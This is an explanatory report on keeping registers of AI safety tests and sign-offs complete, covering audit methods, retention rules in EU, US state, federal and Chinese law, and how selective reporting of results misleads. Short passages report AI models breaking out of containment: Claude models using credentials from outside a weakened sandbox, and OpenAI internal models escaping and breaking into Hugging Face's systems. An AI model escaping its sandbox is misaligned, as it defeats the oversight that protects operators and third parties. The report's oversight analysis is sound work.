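# Keeping registers of AI safety tests and sign-offs complete, and finding what they omit

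## What a register of safety tests is, and what it means for one to be complete

A register of safety tests is a list where an AI developer or a public authority records each safety test and each sign-off for an AI system. A safety test, often called a safety evaluation, is any procedure that measures a model's dangerous capabilities, its harmful behaviour or the safeguards around it. A sign-off is a recorded decision by a named person or body that a model may be released or used. Inspectors later use the register to check what the developer did before release. They can rely on it only if it includes all the tests and sign-offs that took place, and nobody can establish that by reading the register alone.

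### What developers test, and who approves a release

The companies with the most capable models run many tests before a release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model with different safeguards, covers seven areas: catastrophic risks under the company's policy, skill at cyberattacks, responses to harmful requests, safety when the model acts as an agent, alignment (roughly, whether the model behaves as its developer intends), the model's welfare, and general capabilities. Some of these tests are question sets that a computer scores in bulk, while others need people. In one exercise, biologists paired with specialists in language models had 16 hours to design a defence against an engineered crop disease, and independent experts graded the plans.

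Outside organisations run some of the tests. Before Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute and two private organisations, Frontier Design and METR, tested the underlying model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic also tested the model in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios. The rates for four other Claude models ranged from 3.3% for Opus 5.5 to 39% for Mythos 5. A test run is one execution of one safety test on one identified version of a model, so this test accounts for at least five test runs.

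Test results can change the terms of a model's release. OpenAI significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions when GPT-6 Astra became its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability on its own scale (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

Several groups at OpenAI are involved in deciding whether to release a model. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's policy on severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions. The advisory group works from written reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the board committee can also delay a release until the company has resolved safety concerns. In May 2026, OpenAI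 (2026) confirmed that the framework is still the foundation of its approach.

Anthropic draws on outside testers' findings when it decides on a launch. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the company's safety policy by the research centre GovAI, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must approve the risk report if the decision to go ahead rests partly on a marginal risk assessment. This is roughly an assessment of how much danger the company adds to what other developers already create. Anthropic changed its policy in April 2026 so that the trust can also request an external review of risk reports.

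### The register and the system card

The public mostly sees a system card, or model report, which is the developer's published account of a model's testing, usually released with the model. The register is the underlying list, with an entry for each test run and each sign-off, and the developer may keep it internal.

Anthropic tests several snapshots of a model saved during training, but the results in its system card come from the final ones unless it notes otherwise. The exceptions are not easy to find. In its summary of catastrophic risks, Anthropic writes that all the evaluations ran on the final snapshot, but a few pages later it attributes several of the biology scores to an earlier version without the usual safeguards. A reader cannot work out from the card how many runs each version went through, which a register with one entry per run would show.

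A score is not enough to identify a run. Anthropic recently changed its implementation of a virology question set. Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56 with the old implementation and 0.59 with the new one, while Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 with the old and 0.55 with the new, so the order of the two models reversed. Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful, but for record-keeping these are still at least four separate runs.

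Developers also revise system cards after publication. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and on 22 September OpenAI (2026) added a note to the system card that it had updated some alignment evaluations, with the model's results on the new versions in an appendix. A register with dated entries would show whether anyone had those results when the company approved the release, which the card's current text does not.

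A register's completeness also depends on what the developer chooses to publish. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, warn that even a rigorous evaluation can mislead if the report on it is selective. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, observe that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. Staufer and colleagues also scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on how much context they gave, from 0 (none) to 2 (comprehensive), and the average was 0.86. Their method can show where a report gives little or no context, but it can't detect a test that the report never mentioned.

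### Completeness, accuracy and three kinds of gap

Auditors of public data and company accounts have long dealt with this problem, and their terms apply here too. *Assessing Data Reliability* (2019), a guide from the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, defines accuracy as the extent to which recorded data reflect the actual underlying information, and completeness as the extent to which relevant records and fields are present and sufficiently filled in.

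A register of safety tests is accurate if its entries are true. It is complete if it has no omissions, meaning tests or sign-offs that belong in it but are missing. This definition of completeness is narrower than GAO's, which also requires that no fields be empty.

A set of records can be accurate without being complete, or the reverse, and auditors have to assess the two separately. When GAO reviewed US federal spending data for the last quarter of the 2018 fiscal year, it estimated accuracy by comparing a sample of the reported data with agencies' own records and other authoritative sources. But the data were incomplete, because 11 agencies had submitted nothing and awards from 39 financial assistance programmes were missing. Checking the reported awards would not have revealed the missing programmes.

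Three different gaps can make a register look or be incomplete, and it helps to keep them apart:

- **A missing entry.** The test took place and the register has nothing on it. This is the omission defined above.
- **A blank field.** The entry exists but part of it is empty, for instance the version of the model.
- **A missing result.** The entry shows that a test began and nothing about how it came out. The run may have crashed or may still be going, or somebody may have preferred not to write the number down.

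A short program can list every blank field and missing result in a register's entries, and the inspector can take that list to the developer, but a missing entry leaves nothing to list. A field that looks full may still be a problem. For example, in the scheme of *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI evaluations, a field with accurate but partial content passes validation even when more central information is absent.

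### An example with 1,000 test runs

This report uses the following invented example from here on. A developer carries out 1,000 test runs before a release. Its register holds 940 of them, and the inspector knows about only those. Of the 60 missing runs, 5 are failed tests that could have changed the release decision.

"Failed" here means the result fell on the wrong side of a limit, not that the software crashed. Crossing a limit does not always block a release. For example, Anthropic treats any score above 0.80 on either of two long virology tasks as notable. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, and Anthropic released it with biology safeguards in place.

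Suppose the inspector checks all 940 entries against the evidence and finds them all true. The register is then fully accurate and 94% complete, but she cannot calculate the second figure because the total of 1,000 runs does not appear in the register. The same 940 entries would be consistent with 940 runs in total, or with 2,000. A random sample of any size would not help. Her sampling frame, the list from which she draws the sample, is the register itself, so the 60 missing runs cannot be selected.

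Unbroken serial numbers don't show that a register is complete, because a test that never received a number leaves no gap in the sequence. Entries could run from 1 to 940 without a break and still omit tests. ACCA, a professional body for accountants, found in its 2023 reviews of auditors' work that they were relying on unbroken numbering to check that no sales invoices were missing. It described the check as "effectively confirming that the accounting system can count".

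So judging whether a register is complete requires a count from outside it. One possible source is the job log, the record that a computing cluster automatically keeps of every program run on it. If the log shows 1,000 test runs, the inspector learns that 60 are missing from the register, but not whether that is serious. The register would be 94% complete whether the missing runs were all routine repeats or included the five failures, which make up only 0.5% of all runs. To find the missing failures, she has to match individual runs in the log with individual entries in the register.

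### Vouching and tracing

Auditors have names for the two directions in which such a check can go. Vouching starts from a register entry and checks the evidence behind it. Tracing starts from an outside record of an event and checks that the event is in the register. AccountingTools' *Tracing definition* draws the same line for company accounts: tracing follows source documents forward into the accounts to test completeness, and vouching works backward from the accounts to test whether recorded transactions really occurred. (GAO uses "tracing" for both directions, but gives the same advice about which one finds gaps and which one finds false entries.)

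In the example, vouching could expose an entry for a test that never ran, or one that gives a pass where the evidence shows a failure, but it could not find any of the 60 missing from the register. Tracing from the job log could find those, but it would miss a fictitious entry, since an invented test has no line in the log. An inspector who wants to find both false entries and omissions has to use both methods.

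Trained auditors get this wrong, and ACCA lists it among the common faults it finds. Some tested whether all sales had been recorded by taking samples from ledger reports, when they should have started from sales orders or till rolls. Others checked recorded debts to suppliers against invoices, which shows that those debts are valid, but didn't look for unrecorded debts. ACCA suggests looking for these by going through payments and invoices dated after the end of the accounting period.

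PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the US standard on audit evidence, lists completeness separately from whether recorded transactions occurred. An auditor who uses information from the company as evidence must test its accuracy and completeness, or test the company's controls over both. The rule doesn't depend on the information being financial, so an inspector of AI tests could reasonably adopt it unchanged.

Tracing is only as reliable as the outside record. GAO warns that source documents may no longer exist, may never have existed if staff typed the data straight into a system, or may have been altered. Some safety tests may also be hard to identify in the record. An automated question set should be easy enough to recognise in a job log, but an expert probing the model through a chat window may look like any other user.

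### Who relies on the register

Managers use the register first, before the release, and an omission can lead them to a wrong decision. If the leaders in the example had seen the five failures, they might have held the model back or released it with stronger safeguards. Without that information, they approve the model on a record that looks clean. The board also relies on the register, though less directly. Its power to delay a release is of little use if the directors never learn of the failed tests that would justify a delay.

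Illinois now requires large developers to hire a third party every year for an independent audit of compliance (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). An auditor who takes an incomplete register at face value may put their name to a false conclusion, and outsiders often have little to check the register against. In the summer of 2026, METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which internal models had escaped their sandbox and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. People working under those conditions have few ways to make their own count of the tests.

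A regulator that relies on an incomplete register may miss a breach or compare companies wrongly. A developer that records all its failed tests will look worse than a competitor that leaves some out, so a regulator that goes by the registers alone will focus on the more honest company.

Courts are the last to use the register, perhaps years after the release, when someone has been harmed and the parties disagree about what the developer knew at the time. An omission can then deprive the injured person of proof that a test had failed. It can also hurt the developer, because the other 55 missing runs in the example may include tests that the model passed. The developer would have to persuade a judge, without a register entry, that it ran them.

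## What laws and company policies require to be recorded

None of the main AI laws in the EU, the United States or China requires a developer to keep a register with one entry for each test run. Most require the developer to keep only the records that support a document it writes for the public or a regulator. A developer that leaves a failed test out of that document often has no duty to keep the record of the test.

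The table compares the rules that set a period for keeping test records. As of December 2026, only the EU code and California's SB 53 are in effect.

| Rule | Test records to keep | For how long | Penalty for not keeping them |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Descriptions and results of evaluations done under the code | 10 years after the model goes on the market | None in the code itself, which is voluntary |
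| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Test logs and signed test reports | 10 years after the system goes on the market | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| New York, first version (S6953-B, since replaced) | Tests and results used in an assessment, in enough detail to repeat them | Life of the deployment plus 5 years | Up to $10 million, then up to $30 million |
| New York, current version (S8828, from January 2027) | Material that the developer redacts from published documents | 5 years | Not among the penalised breaches |
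| California SB 53 | Material that the developer redacts from published documents | 5 years | Not among the penalised breaches |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Redacted material; evaluators' reports and supporting materials | At least 5 years | Up to $1 million a day for redacted material; no fine for evaluators' materials |

### The EU code of practice

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models are capable enough to pose what it calls systemic risk. These companies can follow a code of practice written by independent experts. The European Commission, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, calls the code a voluntary but adequate way to show compliance with the Act, and lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

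Under that chapter, published by the European Commission (2025), a signatory must write a model report for the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, before it puts a model on the market. This report is not the system card that the public reads. Measure 7.3 requires the developer to include all results of evaluations "relevant to understanding the systemic risks" of the model. The developer must also describe the tasks, the scoring and the methods it used to draw out the model's full abilities, and compare scores across versions of the model.

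The developer must add at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It must also include any particular record of the model's behaviour that materially affects the understanding of a risk. The AI Office can later ask for a larger sample. Five samples show what a test looked like, but they can reveal little about the overall results.

Measure 7.7 gives the AI Office access to the report by the time the model goes on the market. The developer may redact only what national security law requires it to. If the office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late, as long as the developer sends an interim report without delay. The interim report has to justify the release and explain how the model changes the wider risks, but it doesn't have to contain the evaluation results from Measure 7.3, so the office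 could have the developer's reasons for a release three weeks before it gets the test results behind them.

When a developer updates the report, it must add a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed and why. The code's transparency chapter has a similar rule for a separate set of technical documentation, and the European Commission (2025) asks signatories to keep earlier versions of that documentation until 10 years after the model goes on the market. Inspectors can then see what a developer recorded at the time of a release, which a revised system card may no longer show.

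Measure 10.1 covers the records a developer keeps in its own files for the AI Office to request. These include a detailed description of the evaluations it conducted under the chapter, with their results, which it must keep for at least 10 years after the model goes on the market. The developer must also keep track of the "key decisions" in its risk assessment, which would include sign-offs, but it doesn't need to hold those records in one place and may compile them when the office asks. The sentence about 10 years comes before the one about key decisions, so it is unclear whether the period applies to sign-offs.

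Compiling the record later is convenient for the developer but makes the record weaker. Staff who list decisions two years after a release have to find them in emails, meeting notes and chat messages, and some of the people involved will have left. The AI Office would receive a list that looks like a register but was reconstructed afterwards.

### What "relevant" leaves to the developer

The developer decides which results are relevant under Measure 7.3. The code's glossary defines "appropriate", "including" and even "process", but not "relevant".

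Suppose the five failed runs in the example of 1,000 took place on an early snapshot of the model, which the developer then retrained. The developer could leave the results out of the report, arguing that they describe a model it never released. The AI Office could reply that Measure 7.3 calls for a comparison of scores across versions, and that the code's definition of a model includes versions with few or no safeguards. The more closely the early snapshot resembled the released model, the stronger the office's case would be. But the office could object only if it knew about the five runs, and the report would not mention them.

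Measure 10.1 helps somewhat because it covers all evaluations that the developer conducted under the chapter, not only the relevant ones. The AI Office could request this documentation and check whether each evaluation in it also appears in the model report. This check would still miss a test that the developer never treated as part of its systemic risk assessment, such as a research team's trial that produced an alarming result.

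The code carries no fines, but under Article 101 of the Act the Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. One ground is supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in answer to a formal request, so an omission can be an offence in the EU, at least once the Commission has asked for the records. The Act's duties for these models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

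### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The AI Act has stricter documentation rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job or loan applicants. A general-purpose model does not fall under these rules merely because it is powerful, so they will rarely govern the release of a new model by Anthropic or OpenAI. They are still useful for comparison because they come closest to requiring a register.

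Annex IV of the Act lists what the technical documentation for a high-risk system must contain, including the testing procedures, the metrics, and "test logs and all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons". Article 18, in the text on ai-act-law.eu, requires the provider to keep this documentation available to national authorities for 10 years after the system goes on the market. The same period applies to the records of the provider's quality management system.

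Under the EU AI Act, an authority can fine a provider for failing to keep the documentation without proving that the provider lied in a report or that the system harmed anyone. Article 16 lists keeping the documentation among the provider's duties, and Article 99 sets a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching those duties.

Under this wording, a provider could still keep the logs of the tests it used to validate the finished system and throw away those from earlier experiments, arguing that those experiments were not part of its testing procedure. The word "all" makes it harder to leave out test reports, but it doesn't specify when an experiment becomes a test that needs a report.

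The EU postponed these duties, including the duty of providers to keep the logs, in 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, including those for recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

The Act also sets up an EU database where providers must register most stand-alone high-risk systems. An entry includes details such as the provider's name, the system's purpose and whether it is still on the market, but no test results. The database could help an inspector find a system that a provider failed to register. To find a missing test, she would need the technical documentation, which is not public.

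### New York's two versions

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025 as bill S6953-B. This first version required developers to keep a detailed record of their tests. In March 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed S8828, which repeals that version and replaces it with a new article from 1 January 2027.

An earlier print of the first bill, S6953-A from the New York State Senate, would have required a large developer to record information on the specific tests and test results "used in any assessment" of a model before deploying it. The record had to be detailed enough for third parties to replicate the testing procedure, and the developer had to keep it for as long as the model stayed in deployment, plus five years.

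Even this would not have guaranteed a complete register. A developer could run a test, dislike the result and claim it had not used the test in an assessment. The bill also required developers to make the record only "as and when reasonably possible", which allows for delay. State officials could ask to see the developer's safety protocol and audit report, but the print gave them no express right to see the test records.

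The attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation of the transparency section and up to $30 million for later ones. That section included the duty to record tests, so failing to keep the record would have been a violation.

S8828, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, is mainly about publication. It applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Such a developer, if it had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement by the time it deploys a new model. It can publish these summaries in a system card.

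The developer may redact the document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe and justify the redactions, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. This is the only retention duty in S8828, and it covers what the developer wrote in the document and then redacted. In the example, the developer could publish a summary of the 940 recorded runs and redact a few sentences. It would have to keep those sentences for five years, but it could delete all the records of the other 60 runs without violating this provision.

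Large developers must also send a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The office can share these summaries with other government bodies, but they are exempt from public records requests. S8828 gives the office no express right to inspect the unredacted versions of published documents or the test records behind them.

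The attorney general can seek penalties from a large developer for four kinds of breach:

- failing to publish or transmit a required document
- making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about compliance with its safety framework
- failing to report a safety incident
- failing to comply with its own framework

Penalties are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, a tenth of the amounts in the first version. The list of violations that carry these penalties does not include failing to keep the unredacted information.

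The attorney general might still be able to take action over a missing test under one of the listed breaches. If a summary mentions only the tests that a model passed, the attorney general could call it misleading. The developer could respond that the summary was reasonable and written in good faith, which is a defence under S8828. The earlier print of the first bill explicitly prohibited materially misleading "omissions" as well as statements, but only if the developer acted knowingly, which S8828 does not require.

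### Arguments over the change, and California's model

In the opening findings of S8828, the New York legislature found that major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them provide consistent and sufficient information. It concluded that the government and the public need mandatory, standardised disclosures. Governor Hochul also wanted New York and California to share a benchmark.

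California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, was the model. Its record-keeping provisions are almost the same. Developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments, may redact them, and must keep the unredacted information for five years. The law penalises the same four kinds of breach, with a cap of $1 million per violation and no higher cap for repeat offences. California's Office of Emergency Services receives the summaries of risks from internal use.

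The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, made a similar case for uniform rules in 2026, when it asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill because it risked "creating a fragmented regulatory environment". Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the governor signed the bill.

Uniformity is a good reason to have one format for published reports and one set of deadlines, but a weaker reason to drop the duty to keep test records. A developer that keeps detailed records for New York does not break any rule in California, and it would only need to keep them once. The extra storage and staff time cost little compared with training a frontier model.

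Security is a more serious concern. A record detailed enough for someone to replicate a biology or hacking test may contain dangerous information, and the developer has to protect it from theft for the many years it must be kept. But the developer needs much of this material anyway to compare its next model with the last one, and the law could have let it store the most sensitive parts separately.

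The main argument against the change is that a summary is hard to check without the records behind it. Suppose a model released in 2027 harms someone in 2029. Under the first version, an expert could have repeated the developer's tests to check the published results. Under S8828, the developer may have kept only its summary and the redacted passages. Nat Purser, an advocate of compulsory audits at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, told the Associated Press in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) that oversight also gets harder as models become more powerful.

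New York can still fix some of this without a new law. S8828 allows the new office to make rules and to consider more reporting or publication requirements. The office could ask developers how many safety tests they ran in total, which would at least give inspectors a number to compare with the register. It is less clear whether the office could also order developers to keep test records, because the text mentions only reporting and publication.

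### The federal bill

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It would give outsiders far more access to a developer's records than either state law does.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would set two levels of outside checking. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would need an annual audit of whether it follows its own safety framework. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also need a government-licensed evaluator. The evaluator would assess whether the framework and safeguards are adequate, and report at least every six months.

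The annual auditor would have access to all the records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the audit, but the developer could restrict note-taking and copying and insist that the auditor read the material on its premises. The developer would have to keep the audit report for as long as it deploys a model, plus five years, but this duty would not cover the records the auditor examined. If the auditor could not take copies and the developer later deleted the originals, nobody could repeat the audit.

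The rule for licensed evaluators is better. Both the evaluator and the developer would have to keep each assessment report and the "materials supporting the report" for at least five years. The US attorney general and the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post, could see all of it on request. The evaluator would also have to describe any material limits on its access, and its lead assessor would certify that the report "does not omit any material information".

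An assessor can certify this honestly only if she has a way to find omissions. The bill would let her demand the job log if she reasonably needs it, and trace test runs from the log to the register. But the retention duty covers only materials that support the report. If the evaluator never learned of the five failed runs, the records of those runs would not support anything in the report, so this clause would not require the developer to keep them.

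Every developer of a frontier model would have to publish a transparency report on each new model, with information about each catastrophic risk assessment and its results. The summaries of these assessments would have to be machine-readable, so a program could check the published list against the developer's internal register. As in New York, developers could redact the report and would have to keep the redacted information for five years, but they would also have to send an unredacted copy to the Under Secretary.

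The penalties differ between the two halves of the bill. Any breach of the transparency and audit section, including failing to keep redacted information or an audit report, carries a fine of up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. The section on licensed evaluators imposes fines only for listed breaches, which include refusing the evaluator access but leave out failing to keep records for five years. A developer that destroyed the supporting materials could face a court order to comply with the section, though the order might come too late. An evaluator that failed to keep its own copy could lose its licence.

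The bill's future is uncertain. The House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought a combined AI bill could reach a floor vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Democrats have since won both chambers of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. If the current Congress does not pass the bill by early January, a member will have to reintroduce it.

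The rewrite also affects what states could require. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. In an outline from 19 November, Trahan replaced this restriction with a federal minimum that would leave more protective state laws in force, but she had not released the full text by the end of the month. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu, the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, is drafting a separate bill on AI testing, auditing and disclosure that would also set a federal minimum. New York could restore its old record-keeping duty under Trahan's revised approach, but probably could not have done so under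 the original text.

### China's filings

China requires some developers to submit a security assessment to its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, through the regulator's provincial offices. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in effect since August 2023, apply this duty to public services that can influence opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes the large chatbots. The regulator publishes the names of the services that have completed the process, but not their assessments.

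TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024, describes what the assessment should contain. The developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Human reviewers draw at least 1,000 at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The developer then writes a report that marks each requirement as met, not met or not applicable, with supporting evidence. If the developer did the assessment itself, at least three responsible people must sign the report, including the company's legal representative. Much of this content became part of a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, in November 2025.

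Under this rule, the regulator receives the report and the evidence before the public can use the service, which gives it more than a published summary would. The rule is also one of the few that specify who must sign. But the tests mostly concern prohibited or harmful content, and include little on many of the severe risks that Western developers test for, such as help with biological weapons.

Like the other documents, the filing can leave out failed tests. A developer could fail the 1,000-question test twice, adjust the model and file only the third result. That may be proper if the model improved, but the regulator would need the two earlier results to judge whether it did or whether the third sample happened to be easier.

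Under China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which the filing process relies on, the regulator can cancel a filing that a company obtained by hiding relevant facts or providing false materials. In serious cases it can also fine the company 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, roughly $1,400 to $14,000. For a large company, losing permission to offer the service would cost far more than the fine.

### What developers promise to record

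Company policies can go further than the law, especially on sign-offs. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to document the reports its Safety Advisory Group receives and the group's decisions and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, subject to limits on sensitive information. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing and its reasons for going ahead.

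Anthropic's policy centres on risk reports. Since version 3.0 (February 2026), the company has committed to publishing a report every three to six months that explains the risks from its models and the safeguards against them. In some cases outside reviewers examine a version with few or no redactions. When the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust approve a report, they also create a record of their sign-off.

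OpenAI's policy is more explicit about recording an internal decision and the reasons for it, while Anthropic's gives outsiders a better chance of seeing the evidence, at least when a report goes to external review. But both rely on reports that staff write after choosing which results to include. Neither policy commits the company to recording every test run, and a member of OpenAI's advisory group or an external reviewer of Anthropic's report could read the whole report without learning that the register behind it is missing 60 runs.

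The September 2026 accord between President Trump and the heads of several AI companies provides for internal and external auditors to assess safety, but the Associated Press describes it as voluntary. An auditor who found that a developer had kept no record of its failed tests could report the problem, but the developer would face no legal penalty under the accord.

State law can make some company promises binding. Under SB 53, and from January under S8828, a large developer breaks the law if it does not follow the safety framework it publishes under that law. If the developer promises in the framework to log every safety test, a missing entry could lead to a fine, even though neither law requires such a log. The promise has to be in that framework, however. Anthropic publishes a separate compliance framework for California, so a promise that appears only in its Responsible Scaling Policy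 may not count.

This gives developers a reason to promise less. A company that commits to recording every test run takes on a legal risk that a competitor with a vaguer framework avoids. The company can also withdraw the promise later, since S8828 would only require it to publish the changed framework and a justification within 30 days.

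## Which tests need an entry, and what the entry must say

An inspector can't check a developer's promise to log every safety test until the developer defines what counts as a test. In the example of 1,000 test runs, the register holds 940 entries. If the rule is one entry per run, 60 are missing. If the rule is one entry per score in the published system card, and the register has all of those scores, the same register is complete even without the five failed runs. So the inspector needs a rule that was written down before the tests. Otherwise, the developer can answer any complaint about a missing test by saying that it never belonged in the register.

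### Three possible units of entry

A register could have one entry for each test run, for each planned group of runs, or for each final result the developer reports. If the 1,000 runs in the example come from 80 planned groups, and the developer publishes 50 scores, the register would have 1,000, 80 or 50 entries, respectively.

| Unit of entry | Entries in the example | What it hides | What it costs |
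|---|---|---|---|
| Final reported result | 50 | Failed attempts, earlier model versions, unpublished tests | Very little, since staff write up these results anyway |
| Planned group of runs | 80 | Tests that nobody planned; individual runs, if the entry gives only a summary | Staff time to write a plan before testing |
| Test run | 1,000 | The reason for each run, and which runs belong together | Software to create the entries, and work to sort them later |

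The planned group is the unit researchers use when they register a study in advance. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a preregistration protocol for AI evaluations. A plan states how many runs the developer intended, so an inspector who finds only three results from five planned runs knows to ask about the other two. But the register will omit any test that a researcher runs without a plan. Registering studies in advance can also lengthen projects and add to researchers' stress, according to evidence cited in *Reproducibility* (2025), although researchers recommend the practice overall.

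*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a public database of AI test results that is the best existing template for a register of single runs. Each record covers one run and has its own identifier. Two runs with the same listed settings get separate records, because they may differ in some way that nobody wrote down. For example, evaluators have published scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 for LLaMA 65B on the same general-knowledge exam, and the gap turned out to come from different testing software. The database keeps both scores. The drawback is that analysts have to work out which records are duplicates. Still, keeping records costs little compared with repeating the runs in the database, which Batzner and colleagues estimate would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

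The test run is the best basic unit, because an inspector can combine runs into groups but cannot recover single runs from a summary. Each entry should name the planned group of runs it belongs to, if any, and the plan should have its own entry. When people test a model by hand, one session by one tester on one version can count as a run.

### Why a final pass can mislead

Suppose a model's answers vary so much that it passes a certain safety test only 20% of the time. If the runs are independent, it fails ten in a row with probability 0.8^10, or about 11%, so it has about an 89% chance of passing at least once in ten runs. A developer that repeats the test up to ten times and records only a pass will therefore usually have a pass on the register. A register with all ten runs would show, on average, two passes and eight failures.

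Selection also makes a pass much weaker as evidence. A safer model that passes 95% of the time is almost five times as likely as this model to pass on a single attempt. If each can take the test ten times, the safer model is almost certain to pass at least once, but this one still has an 89% chance, so an inspector who sees only the final pass can hardly tell them apart.

The 89% is a high estimate if some failures come from a flaw that shows up in every run. Developers also have good reasons to repeat a test, for instance after retraining the model. The register would then show failures on one version and a pass on another, which is useful to know.

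### The Leaderboard Illusion

Likewise, the best of several noisy scores is higher, on average, than a single one, even if all the models are equally good. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) investigated this on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each AI model.

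The researchers combined data on 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. Several of the researchers were from Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. To find models being tested privately, they also collected about 5,800 comparisons between January and March 2025, including anonymous models' answers about their identity. They found 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4's release, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that process images. Companies could test many variants, release the best one and leave the other scores unpublished.

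Singh and colleagues used a simulation to estimate the benefit of submitting several variants, but their figures are inconsistent, with about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. In a real experiment, they submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. They called on the leaderboard to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants.

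Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the simulation had nothing to do with real results because the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. It put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and said the gain fades as new votes come in. It also said that the scores of the two identical copies were within the margin of error, and that any provider could test as many variants as capacity allowed. Under its September 2025 policy, Arena (then called LMArena) marks the score of a model it tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

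Arena is probably right that the simulation exaggerates the gain. The two identical copies' scores each had a margin of error of roughly 20 points either way. If these are 95% intervals, publishing the better of two such scores would add only about 6 points on average. Choosing between variants that differ could raise the score more, but part of that gain would reflect a better model.

The new votes correct the published score, but the scores of the withdrawn variants remain private. The programmer Simon Willison made this objection to an earlier reply from Arena, arguing that the missing scores would help people judge how well companies build models. A safety tester could still use Arena's remedy by rerunning the test after choosing which version to release and giving the new result the most weight. The register would also need the earlier runs, since they show how often the test failed.

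### Boundary cases

The developer should make an entry whenever anyone starts a safety test on an identified version of a model. This rule settles most of the difficult cases. Because the entry exists before the result, nobody can leave out a run after seeing a bad score.

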